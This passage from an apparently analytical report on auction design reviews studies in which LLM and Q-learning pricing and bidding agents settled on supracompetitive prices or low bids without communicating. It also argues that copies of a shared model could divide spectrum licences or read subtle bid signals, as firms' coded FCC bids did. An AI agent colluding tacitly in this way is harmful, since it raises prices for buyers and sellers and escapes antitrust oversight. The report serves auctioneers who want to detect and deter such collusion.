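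Infrequent retraining favours high prices because each update then draws on more results. With few results, bad luck can push the propensity below 0.154, after which it tends to keep falling. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, starting from a propensity of 0.5. The sellers ended up with high prices in 15% of runs when the developer retrained after every round, 70% when it did so every 4 rounds, 95% every 16 and 100% every 64. Developers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, so real batches would be large. The propensity would also rise slowly. At the learning rate used in the simulations, it would take ten large-batch updates, or five to ten years, to go from 0.50 to about 0.71.

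The theory also requires a good deal of correlation. At a propensity of 1/2, the critical fidelity of 0.789 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3 between the two sellers' choices. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, the correlation between copies' bids was only 0.147 even at a temperature of 0, though those agents had different instructions. A correlation that low would be enough only if sellers gained very little by undercutting a high price.

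Cao and Hu's revised paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), concludes that using several AI providers pushes a market towards competition. Experiments with mixed markets only partly support this conclusion.

### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 set prices without exchanging messages. Two identical agents with instructions to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The experimenters then changed one of the two agents:

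| Change to one agent | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| Has less access to market data | 7% |
| Runs on a smaller model (14 billion parameters instead of 32 billion) | 21% |
| Uses Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method | 2% to 8% |

The first two changes weaken the threat that sustains high prices. An impatient agent gives little weight to losses from a future price war, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell when to start a price war. A smaller model still has the same goal and data as the larger one. When the two were paired, the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, though prices took longer to settle.

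The result for patience is weaker evidence that variety lowers prices than it first appears. Two impatient agents charged roughly the competitive price, so the two uniform markets average 11%, almost the same as the mixed market's 10%. The price fell because one of the agents was impatient, and making both impatient would have lowered it further.

As in Tolety's auctions, adding more agents eventually brought prices closer to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above that level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The rise at three may be partly due to the benchmark, since adding sellers usually lowers the competitive price and leaves more room above it.

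### Mixing models from different developers

Lee (2026) ran the most direct test in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Four agents set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The agents used the cheapest models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested each model with all four agents using it, every pair of models with two agents each, and all four models with one agent each, running each combination 20 times.

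The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the sellers' gain on a scale from 0% at the competitive profit to 100% at the monopoly profit. The figures in brackets are averages across the one-model markets for the same models.

| Models | Average price | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
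| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 (2.10) | 92% (76%) |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 (1.90) | 73% (48%) |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 (1.71) | 33% (52%) |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 (2.46) | 35% (29%) |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 (2.27) | −4% (32%) |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 (2.07) | −11% (4%) |
| All four | 1.41 (2.08) | 2% (40%) |

Low profits did not always mean that the agents were competing. The GPT agents mostly drifted above the monopoly price that a cartel would have charged, and lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing.

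Mixing models had no consistent effect on profits. The sellers' gain averaged 31% across the mixed markets and 40% in the one-model markets, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek raised profits, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT lowered them. On Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixture and its one-model markets remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in profits in the four-model market narrowly passed a second test.

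Mixing models helped buyers more than the profits suggest. In every mixture, the average price was below the average for the same models alone, and the four-model market had the lowest price of all. Much of this improvement came from breaking up one-model markets whose prices were above the monopoly level. Whether a particular buyer gains depends on which models its suppliers use at the start. If they all use DeepSeek, the buyer's price rises from 1.51 to 1.82 when half of them switch to Gemini. If they all use Claude, the price rises from 1.91 to 2.08 when half switch to Gemini, but falls to 1.51 when all switch to DeepSeek, even though they still share a model.

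Opening prices explain much of this pattern. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices in the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting, even to rivals who undercut them. A market with Gemini in it therefore tended to settle at a high price. In Cao and Hu's theory, by contrast, a second provider only weakens the link between the shared model and the sellers' prices, and has no pricing tendency of its own that could raise them.

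Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of firms chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs running models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. The experiments suggest that using different models doesn't reliably keep prices down, and that the choice of model can matter more than whether bidders share it. But the ranking of models won't last. Lee used cheap models with little or no reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in Fish and colleagues' test than GPT-5 nano did in Lee's.

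### Which results may carry over to auctions

Cao and Hu, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all studied markets with posted prices, where a seller who charges slightly more than its rivals still makes some sales. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents could hold a price of 1.85 while DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 and earned more. In an auction for a single contract, the Gemini agents would have won nothing, so this kind of price leadership would probably fail unless the bidders took turns winning.

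Bidders in an auction also have a stronger incentive to outbid each other than sellers in a market have to undercut each other. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while its three rivals keep theirs raises its profit by about 70%. If four bidders in a first-price auction value the item equally and tie at a bid well below that value, one that adds a cent wins every time instead of a quarter of the time, so its profit roughly quadruples.

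Cao and Hu's mechanism could still work in an auction if a developer retrained the model on the bidders' profits. Suppose an object is worth 100 to each of two bidders, and a shared model advises each to bid either 10 or 55. If both bid 10, each earns 45 on average. If both bid 55, each earns 22.5. If the bids differ, the higher bidder earns 45 and the other earns nothing. When the model gives each piece of advice equally often, the low bid earns more on average than the high bid if both bidders get the same advice more than two-thirds of the time, as in the pricing example. But a bidder who ignored the advice and bid 11 against a rival's 10 would earn 89.

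Fish and colleagues found that agents were sensitive to their instructions in both pricing and auctions. The evidence on mixing models in auctions is much weaker, because the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' mixed market could chat and the differences were small. Lee's results also show that tests of each model alone don't predict how a mixture will behave. An auctioneer running sample lots should therefore use the same combination of models and instructions that the bidders will use, over enough rounds for the agents to react to one another.

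## Choosing the format, reserve price and feedback

An auctioneer chooses the format, the reserve price, the size and timing of the lots, and what bidders learn afterwards, though it usually can't choose which models the bidders run. The best choices depend on whether the main worry is a ring of bidders who have agreed to collude or software that drifts to low bids without an agreement.

### Which formats hold a ring together

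*Bidding Rings and the Design of Anti-Collusion Measures for Auctions and Procurements* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues) gives an example with four bidders, A to D, who value an object at 80, 60, 40 and 20. If they compete, A wins and pays 60 in both an ascending auction and a first-price auction. The ascending price stops when B drops out at 60. In the first-price auction, each bidder offers three-quarters of its value, so A bids 60.

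Suppose A, B and C form a ring and agree that only A will bid. In an ascending auction, D drops out at 20 and A pays 20. B can't gain by breaking the agreement, because A would keep bidding up to 80. In a first-price auction, A has to lower its sealed bid to about 20 to make the same gain. B can then win with a bid of 30 and make a profit of 30. A could deter B only by bidding close to 60, which is what it would pay without a ring.

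*Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that rings are stable in ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx) extended the comparison to rings that leave some bidders out and whose members don't know one another's values. If such a ring can only recommend bids and arrange payments, it can suppress all competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. In a first-price auction, the ring must sometimes have another member bid just below the winner. Otherwise the winner would lower its own bid, and a third member could profitably cheat by outbidding the winner.

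A ring that controls its members' bids by submitting them itself can suppress competition among them in both formats, as long as membership remains profitable. A bidding service that acts for several rivals could have this control over their bids. Marshall and Marx also found that the ring cannot suppress all competition among its members in a first-price auction if they can place extra bids under other names. An auctioneer could therefore require bidding services to let their clients bid separately.

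First-price rules make it profitable to cheat on a collusive agreement, but bidders don't always cheat, and the laboratory evidence that the format deters collusion is mixed. In *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019) put students in groups of three, showed them one another's values, and told them about a non-binding agreement that only the bidder with the highest value would enter. More groups kept to the agreement in ascending auctions, and first-price auctions raised more money. But in *Collusion through communication in auctions*, where bidders could exchange messages and side payments, over 70% of auctions ended near the minimum price and the format made little difference.

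### Which formats attract bidders

The format also affects who bids. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, Klemperer (2002) argues that ascending auctions deter weaker bidders because the strongest bidder can always respond to a higher offer. In 1995 Glaxo bought the drug company Wellcome for its first bid of £9 billion. Two rivals had considered offering about £10 billion and £11 billion, but stayed out because Wellcome was worth slightly more to Glaxo and bidding would have cost them tens of millions.

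Switzerland used an ascending auction to sell four mobile-phone licences in 2000. In the week before the sale, the field shrank from nine bidders to four, partly because the government allowed last-minute joint bids. The licences sold at the reserve price, which per head was one-thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised.

Sealed bids give a weaker bidder a better chance of winning, since the favourite may bid too low, but they can't guarantee competition. When Britain sold regional television franchises by sealed bid in 1991, the only bidder for the Midlands worked out that it had no rival. It offered a twentieth of a penny per head of population, while several other regions sold for £9 to £16 per head.

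Klemperer suggests a hybrid called the Anglo-Dutch auction. The price rises openly until two bidders remain, and each then makes a final sealed offer. The open stage lets bidders learn about the object's value from one another, and the sealed stage gives the weaker finalist a chance to win. If the bidders share a model, they learn less from the open stage because their rivals' bids contain the same error as their own.

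### When learning software bids low

The case for first-price auctions assumes that bidders recognise a profitable chance to cheat and take it, which simple learning software may not do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders who each valued an object at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each possible bid earns, usually makes the bid with the best estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. Over 1,000 runs of up to a million auctions, average revenue settled at 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price ones.

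To see why, suppose that both programs are bidding 0.30 in a first-price auction, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average:

1. One program tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65, so it keeps bidding 0.35.
2. The other now loses every time, and its estimate for 0.30 falls. It experiments until it also settles on 0.35.
3. Each program again wins half the time, but now earns only 0.325. The first program still remembers 0.30 as a bid that earned 0.35, because it updates only the estimate for the bid it makes. It goes back to 0.30, and the other has reason to come down too.

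In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival at 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It gains nothing by choosing the lower bid, so when the two programs next make equal bids, those bids tend to be high. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations, such as the difficulty of finding profitable bids by chance, but none explained the price gap between the two formats. When they artificially biased the programs towards low bids, prices fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

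Telling each bidder the lowest bid that would have won brought first-price revenue close to the competitive level. With this information, a program can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates. After the move to 0.35, it learns that 0.30 would now lose, so there is no reason to go back to it. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

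These programs all placed the same fixed value on the item and kept no record of past winners. They bid low less often with a third bidder, but low bids became common again when the programs gave more weight to future profit. Language-model agents can behave differently from these programs. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 bidders were told after each auction what bid would have won, but still bid low under one wording of their instructions.

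### Low bids without collusion

Bidders' goals can also cause low revenue in a first-price auction. Advertisers often give a bidding agent a fixed budget and judge the agent by its return on investment (profit divided by the price paid). Bichler, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, worked out how such agents bid in equilibrium.

In the five-bidder baseline, suppose the four rivals each bid 3/4 of value. A bidder with value $v$ who cares about return on investment chooses $b$ to maximise

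$$\frac{v-b}{b}\left(\frac{b}{75}\right)^4 ,$$

which gives $3(v-b)=b$, or $b=\tfrac34 v$. Profit-seeking bidders would offer 4/5. The seller's expected revenue therefore falls from 66.7 to 62.5, although no bidder is colluding. In a second-price auction it stays at 66.7, because bidding one's value is still the best strategy.

The loss is much larger with few bidders. With two bidders and a reserve price of 5, the formulas in the study give 33.6 for a second-price auction and 18.4 for a first-price one.

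Bichler and colleagues also had three learning algorithms bid for return on investment, with values redrawn every round. The bids settled near the equilibrium rather than below it, even when different algorithms competed. This suggests that Banchio and Skrzypacz's result depends on their algorithm and set-up. The study doesn't show that collusion is rare in real advertising markets, where demand, budgets and rivals keep changing.

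A first-price auction is the better starting point for a large, occasional contract where the main danger is a bidding ring. There is a stronger case for a second-price auction when software bids in thousands of small auctions a day, especially if it targets return on investment. There is too little evidence on language-model agents to settle the choice, so an auctioneer should try both formats on sample lots.

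### Setting the reserve price

In any auction format, a reserve price limits what a ring can take. Klemperer says that reserves set too low made many failed auctions worse, and that officials resist high ones because an unsold object looks like a failure. A low reserve also makes collusion more attractive, since bidders gain more by ending the auction early.

In the five-bidder baseline, write the reserve price as $100x$. Expected revenue is

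- with competition: $100\left(\tfrac23+x^5-\tfrac53x^6\right)$
- with a ring of all five: $100\,x\,(1-x^5)$

The ring pays exactly the reserve whenever at least one member values the object that highly. The seller gets the same amount whether the ring picks its highest-value member or every copy of a model bids the reserve and a lottery decides. Revenue is highest at a reserve of 50 against competition and about 70 against the ring:

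| Reserve price | Revenue with competition | Revenue with a ring of all five | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.2 | 48.4 | 3% |
| 60 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 8% |
| 70 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 17% |

Raising the reserve from 50 to 70 costs the seller 3.3 per auction if the bidders compete and gains 9.8 if they collude, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a full ring is above about 25%. A reserve of 60 is better for a seller with only a mild suspicion of collusion. It costs 0.5 if the bidders compete and gains 6.9 if they collude, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a ring is above about 7%.

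These figures assume that the seller knows the distribution of values and gets nothing from an unsold object. The seller should not base its reserve only on an estimate from the bidders' model, since an estimate that is too low would lower both the bids and the reserve. A buyer in procurement may also find it hard to refuse every offer. Kovacic and colleagues suggest arranging a supplier of last resort, so that the threat not to buy is believable.

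When bidders use learning software, a reserve price may raise only the lowest prices. Bids below 0.2 disappeared when Banchio and Skrzypacz set a reserve of 0.2, but the programs otherwise bid much as before.

### Recruiting outsiders and changing the lots

Adding an independent bidder can increase revenue more than raising the reserve. Suppose the seller keeps the reserve at 50 in a second-price auction and recruits a sixth bidder who won't join the ring. Expected revenue rises from 48.4 to 59.5 if the other five collude, and from 67.2 to 71.7 if they compete.

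A bidder that uses a different model is a reasonable one to recruit, particularly if it also has its own data. But adding a different model can raise prices, as it sometimes did in Lee's experiments. The auctioneer can make entry easier by shortening the paperwork or paying part of the cost of preparing a bid.

Kovacic and colleagues advise holding fewer auctions, with larger lots and at irregular intervals, because a ring relies on future auctions to punish cheats. Members will keep to the baseline's five-member lottery only if they value profit in the next auction at 92% or more of the same profit today. A firm that discounts future profit by 1% a month values profit from an auction a month away at 99% of the same profit today, and profit from one a year away at 89%, so the lottery would survive monthly auctions but not annual ones.

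Fewer lots also mean fewer contracts to divide among the members of a ring that shares out contracts instead of money, as the Texas dairies did. However, small firms may be unable to bid for very large lots, and losing those bidders could cost the seller more than it gains from having fewer lots. Infrequent auctions also produce less data for detecting collusion.

### Deciding what to publish

Before the auction, a seller generally benefits from publishing what it knows about the object, but publishing the results afterwards is riskier. Marshall and Marx note that a bidding ring that learns who won and can tie its side payments to that information can suppress all competition among its members, even in a first-price auction. Kovacic and colleagues advise sellers not to reveal losing bids, though they accept that hiding the winner's name is often impossible. They also advise against letting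 the current supplier match the best rival offer when switching suppliers is cheap, because the right to match lets that supplier see and respond to any departure from a collusive agreement.

This advice conflicts with the finding that feedback made learning software compete. A possible compromise is to tell each bidder privately what bid would have won, without naming anyone or listing the other bids. A losing ring member would still learn the winning price, which may be enough to expose a cheat. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that programs able to remember recent bids could use the extra information to collude. The auctioneer should therefore compare prices on sample lots with and without the feedback.

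Whatever it publishes, the auctioneer should keep a full record of all the bids and tell bidders beforehand that investigators may see it.

### How a wrong choice shows in the data

If the reserve is too low and the bidders are colluding, sales bunch at the reserve price. In the baseline with a second-price auction and a reserve of 50, competing bidders would pay exactly the reserve in 16% of sales, and a ring of all five would pay it in every sale. The contrast is weaker at a reserve of 70, where competing bidders would pay exactly the reserve in 43% of sales. If far more lots go unsold than the seller expected, the reserve may be too high, or a shared model may be undervaluing the lots.

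When a format discourages entry, firms ask for the documents but never bid, or the number of bidders falls just before the sale. In a first-price auction, learning software may produce long runs of equal low bids, separated by short bursts of outbidding. A bidding ring that can't control its members may produce pairs of nearly equal bids, sometimes among the losing bids. In 43 of 434 sealed-bid timber auctions, Marshall and Marx found bids within 1% of each other and at least 20% above the reserve. They treat this only as a reason to look further.

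Bidders who seek return on investment produce low revenue in first-price auctions even without colluding, so low revenue needs a separate check. The auctioneer can rerun the agents on sample lots, instructing them to maximise profit and changing nothing else. If the bids rise to the competitive level, the original objective probably caused the low revenue.

Comparing revenue before and after a change of format is unreliable, since demand and the set of bidders may change at the same time. An auctioneer with many similar lots can instead assign formats at random. Each format should run for a block of consecutive auctions, so that the agents have time to adapt to it.

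## Stopping bidders from signalling through their bids

A seller with many related objects can auction them all at once. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio frequencies, did this in the 1990s with a format called the simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, a firm can raise the bid on any licence. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them, and the highest bidders then pay what they bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the firm that made it.

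Bidders who can see and respond to one another's bids may gain more by sharing licences than by competing for them. Suppose two bidders each want two identical licences. Each bidder values the two licences equally, and the value per licence is drawn independently for each bidder, uniformly from 0 to 100. If they compete, the price rises until the bidder with the lower value drops out and the other buys both. A bidder with a value of 80 then earns 64 on average. If each settles for one licence at the start, the price stays at zero and the same bidder earns 80. Cramton and Schwartz (1999) explain in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* that, under certain assumptions about the bidders' beliefs, splitting the licences immediately is the only equilibrium. The seller then gets nothing, instead of the average of 66.7 it would get if they competed.

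Real licences differ, so firms also have to work out who takes which, and to deter rivals from bidding on the wrong ones. They can do both through their bids. If a rival outbids a firm on a licence it wants, the firm can retaliate by bidding on a licence that the rival leads. The rival then has to pay more to win that licence. Retaliating costs the firm nothing if the rival bids again, but otherwise the firm may have to buy a licence it didn't want.

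### Codes in the last three digits

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Firms could bid any whole number of dollars above the minimum. On a bid of several hundred thousand dollars, the last three digits cost almost nothing, and some firms used them to name a market. Cramton and Schwartz show how USWest did this to a rival, McLeod:

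1. In round 58, McLeod bid $795,000 for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest replied in round 59 with $875,000. It also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had bid $287,000 in round 24.
2. McLeod bid $345,000 to recover Waterloo, but in round 62 it bid $963,000 for Rochester.
3. In round 64, USWest bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $56,000.
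4. McLeod bid $69,000 to recover Marshalltown and never bid for Rochester again.

Retaliation could also work without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had been the high bidder for over a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000 and let NorthCoast have Canton. NorthCoast's bids usually ended in 011, so those digits were not a code.

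### What the signalling firms gained

Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids and confirmed 37 episodes of retaliation, 23 of them with codes. The signalling firm won the licence it wanted within five rounds in 12 of the 23 episodes with codes and 7 of the 14 without, so codes seem to have made little difference to the success rate. Retaliation without codes may have worked more often than this count shows, because the researchers left out some cases where the rival gave in at once but could have done so by coincidence.

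Six of the 153 registered bidders started 32 of the 37 episodes. Those six won 476 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum when weighted by population. On the two blocks open to all firms, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Adjusted for differences between markets, the prices were $3.06 and $4.41, a discount of 31%. (The paper gives 36% because it divides by the average of the two prices, and its conclusion gives 25%.) On the third block, which the FCC reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same before adjustment. Cramton and Schwartz conclude that more competition guards effectively against signalling.

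The discount doesn't prove that signalling lowered prices. AT&T won 223 of the 476 licences but started only four episodes, so the comparison depends heavily on one large firm. Sprint, which didn't signal, paid unusually high prices, and without it the other bidders' unadjusted average falls from $4.34 to $3.58.

The direct losses were small. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that successful signalling cost the government $12 million to $18 million on the licences concerned, under 1% of the auction's revenue. Retaliation raised prices on the licences used as punishment by about $5.5 million. But the threat of retaliation could have kept prices down on other licences without anyone carrying it out, since firms retaliate only when a rival is already competing hard. The true loss could therefore be much larger, but its size can't be determined from these data.

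### The case against Mercury PCS

The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) also describes the bids of a third firm, Mercury PCS. Mercury and High Plains Wireless were the last two firms bidding for a licence in Lubbock, Texas, which was market 264. High Plains was also leading in Amarillo, market 013. In round 117, Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, ending the bid with Amarillo's market number, which the department interpreted as a threat to bid for Amarillo next. High Plains kept bidding for Lubbock, and in round 121 Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending that bid with Lubbock's number. High Plains regained the lead in Amarillo and bid for Lubbock again, so Mercury repeated the exchange. After Mercury bid $2,326,013 for Lubbock in round 127, High Plains never bid there again and Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo.

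The Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century on 10 November 1998, alleging that each had used codes to reach an illegal agreement with a rival. The head of its antitrust division said the invitations were as clear as any made "in person or by phone" (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998).

All three firms settled the same day. Mercury's settlement banned it for ten years from agreeing with rivals on prices or on who would take which licence, and from including anything in its bids that identified a licence. The department did not seek damages because it thought a trial would be too costly and risky. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1999) made the settlement binding without a trial or any admission by Mercury, so the case did not establish whether coded bids amount to an agreement.

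### An offer to split the German market

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in a simultaneous ascending auction with only two serious bidders, Mannesmann and T-Mobil. Klemperer describes how Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Each new bid had to be at least 10% above the old one, which made the next bid on blocks 1 to 5 about 20 million. T-Mobil bid 20 million on those blocks and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with each firm holding half the blocks at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said there had been no agreement, but that Mannesmann's first bid was a clear offer.

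### What each remedy closes

The FCC has changed its rules several times since the 1996 auction. The main remedies work against different parts of the problem:

| Rule | What it prevents | What bidders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders choose from a short menu of preset amounts | Codes in the last digits and very large jumps | Retaliate with an ordinary bid |
| The auctioneer conceals who made each bid | Identifying the rival to punish | Guess, if there are few bidders |
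| Bidders can withdraw bids in only a few rounds | Threatening a rival with a bid and then taking it back | Retaliate and rely on the rival to bid again |
| The auctioneer sets one price for each licence in each round | Signalling through the size of a bid | Signal through the choice of licences |

Restricting bids to a menu of amounts would not have stopped Mannesmann, which could have bid one step on half the blocks and two steps on the rest. Concealing names would not have helped either, since T-Mobil had only one serious rival. A single price per round would have removed that signal, but Mannesmann could still have signalled by bidding on only five blocks. A higher reserve price would at least have limited the seller's loss.

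Concealment also has drawbacks. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, report that the mobile operator MetroPCS objected to it on behalf of small firms, whose lenders are reassured by seeing which other companies value a licence. This objection is weaker if the bidders share a model, because rivals' bids then reveal less about the licence's value.

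### Whether the FCC's changes worked

Bajari and Yeo compared four large FCC auctions held between 1995 and 2008. In the first, firms could type any amount, and 4.3% of bids were more than 5% above the minimum. In the next two, firms chose from nine preset amounts, and only about 1% of bids were that far above the minimum. The largest preset amount was typically 80% to 90% above the standing bid. The share fell to 0.03% in the 2008 auction, but by then bidders had at most three amounts to choose from, so the drop is weak evidence about their intentions.

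Restricting bids to preset amounts didn't end retaliation. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had led since round 55. T-Mobile immediately took back Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. Cavalier recovered Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again. The FCC had planned to conceal bidders' identities in that auction if competition looked weak, which it defined as bidders having the right to bid on less than three times as much spectrum as was for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

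The FCC concealed bidders' identities in 2008. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, episodes of apparent retaliation fell from 38 in 2006 to 17 in 2008, even though bidders made more than twice as many bids. The definition probably also counts coincidences, since firms in 2008 could no longer see whom to punish. If coincidences were equally common per bid in 2006, they would account for about 8 of that year's 38 episodes.

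Bajari and Yeo also checked whether firms that switched licences moved towards those that had become relatively cheaper, as firms bidding simply for the best value would. This became more common over the four auctions. Bajari and Yeo think the new rules probably made collusion harder, but stress that the licences, the firms and the opening prices changed too. Their comparison also leaves out the 1996 auction, where Cramton and Schwartz found the codes.

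The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) went further in its rules for selling 200 licences from June 2026. The auction uses a format called "clock-1", in which the bidding system announces a price for each licence and raises it while more than one firm wants the licence. Bidding ends when no licence has more than one taker, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) explains. The rules also limit what bidders learn about one another during the auction. A "no excess supply" rule restricts bidders' freedom to drop licences, so a firm that bids on a rival's licence as a threat risks having to buy it.

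### Code bidding in an Indian vegetable market

Signalling might also occur in much smaller auctions. Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026), in *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, studied auctions of eight vegetables at two markets in West Bengal that use e-NAM, India's online agricultural market. Each lot attracted one to seven bids. Traders could see recent deliveries and sales, and a seller could reject the best bid and offer the lot again later. Das and colleagues conclude that traders coordinated tacitly, which reduced price competition.

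However, what they call code bidding differs from the FCC episode in that traders keep their bids slightly above a recent average. This can divide the lots between them. For example, if one trader bids 100 and 120 on two lots and another bids just over 110 on both, each wins one.

This is weak evidence of signalling. Traders who bid independently but look at the same recent prices would also bid close to the average. The platform doesn't publish losing bids or full bidding histories, and Das and colleagues say that the data don't establish whether traders can see the average. They also accept that alternating wins don't prove collusion.

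### What changes when the bidders share a model

The codes in the FCC auction made the bids less ambiguous. The Department of Justice noted that a firm might bid on a rival's licence because it wanted the licence, because the price looked low, or to keep its right to bid in later rounds. If both firms use the same AI model, the rival can ask its own copy what such a bid would be for, and so may recognise retaliation even without a code.

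Copies might not need an opening offer either. They all see the same map, licence numbers and public record of where each firm already operates. If every copy concludes that firms should take the licences next to their existing networks, the firms can divide the country before the first round. Preset amounts and concealed bids don't prevent this, because the copies use facts that were public before the auction began.

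Concealing bidders' identities still makes it harder to punish a firm that departs from the split, but less so when the firms share a rule. If the rule gives Lubbock to one firm and Amarillo to another, each knows which licence the other is probably leading, even though the auction system hides it. That is enough to retaliate when there are only two bidders, but with ten, a firm that loses its lead still can't tell which of the other nine outbid it.

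Bidders can also signal through their choices from a menu of preset amounts. If a firm can bid any of nine amounts on each of ten licences, or not bid, it can submit ten billion different combinations in one round, compared with 1,024 if each licence has a single price. People can use only the few patterns that a rival would notice and understand, but copies of a model might interpret subtler ones in the same way without the firms agreeing on a code.

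Closing these channels is still worthwhile, particularly against firms that would collude deliberately, but it should reduce the risk less when bidders already respond alike. The auctioneer then has to rely more on reserve prices, larger lots and independent bidders. It could also show each firm the licences under different labels and in a different order, which would disrupt a split based on licence numbers but not one based on geography.

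The experiments with copies of a model don't show how large this effect is. Ballestero and colleagues had copies match words and numbers, and Fish and colleagues had them bid for one object at a time, so neither tested whether copies can divide many licences. An auctioneer can test this on sample lots by running the agents with all bids and names visible, then with a single price per licence and the names hidden. It would run both auctions with copies of one model and again with different models. If hiding the information raises prices much more when the models differ, the copies are probably coordinating without the signals.

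## Using mechanisms with a guarantee against coalitions

Reserve prices, sealed bids and concealed names make collusion harder or less profitable, but they don't rule it out. Theorists have therefore looked for mechanisms with a proof that no group of bidders can gain by misreporting together, or that the seller loses nothing if a group tries. Each proof covers only some groups and some ways of cheating.

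### What a guarantee can promise

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the object at 10, 9 and 1. If all bid truthfully, the highest bidder pays 9 and earns 1, and the others earn nothing. No bidder can gain by changing its bid alone, so truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium.

A strong equilibrium meets a stricter condition, that no group can change its bids so that every member gains. Truthful bidding meets this condition if bidders can't randomise their bids, because the auction has only one winner and two bidders can't both gain. Randomising lets both gain. In an example from *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004), the two strongest bidders each pick a random bid between 1 and 2. Each wins half the time at an average price of 1.33, so they earn 4.3 and 3.8 on average.

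That agreement wouldn't last, since either bidder could bid above 2 and win every time. Because such agreements can break down, *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) proposed a weaker test. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group has a profitable deviation that its members would stick to. Truthful bidding passes this test in the example.

It fails again if the two bidders can see the same coin toss. Suppose the winner of the toss bids 10 and the loser bids nothing. The bidders then earn 4.5 and 4 on average, and the loser can't gain by bidding more than 10. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that a test for coalitions should allow such correlated play, because bidders who can talk beforehand can arrange it. Copies of a model that read the same public data might have a shared signal without talking.

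These tests apply to one pattern of play, but a seller who doesn't know the bidders' values needs truthful bidding to be safe whatever the values are. For groups of a given size, each guarantee in this table is at least as strict as the one above it:

| Guarantee | What no group can do | Does the example pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak group strategy-proofness | Make every member better off | Only if bids are fixed |
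| Strong group strategy-proofness | Make one member better off and none worse off | No |
| $t$-truthfulness | Raise the combined profit of up to $t$ members | No, for $t\ge2$ |
| Reallocation-proofness | Raise combined profit by exchanging money or objects | No |

The example fails the last three guarantees because the bidder with a value of 9 loses nothing by staying out, and its absence raises the winner's profit from 1 to 9.

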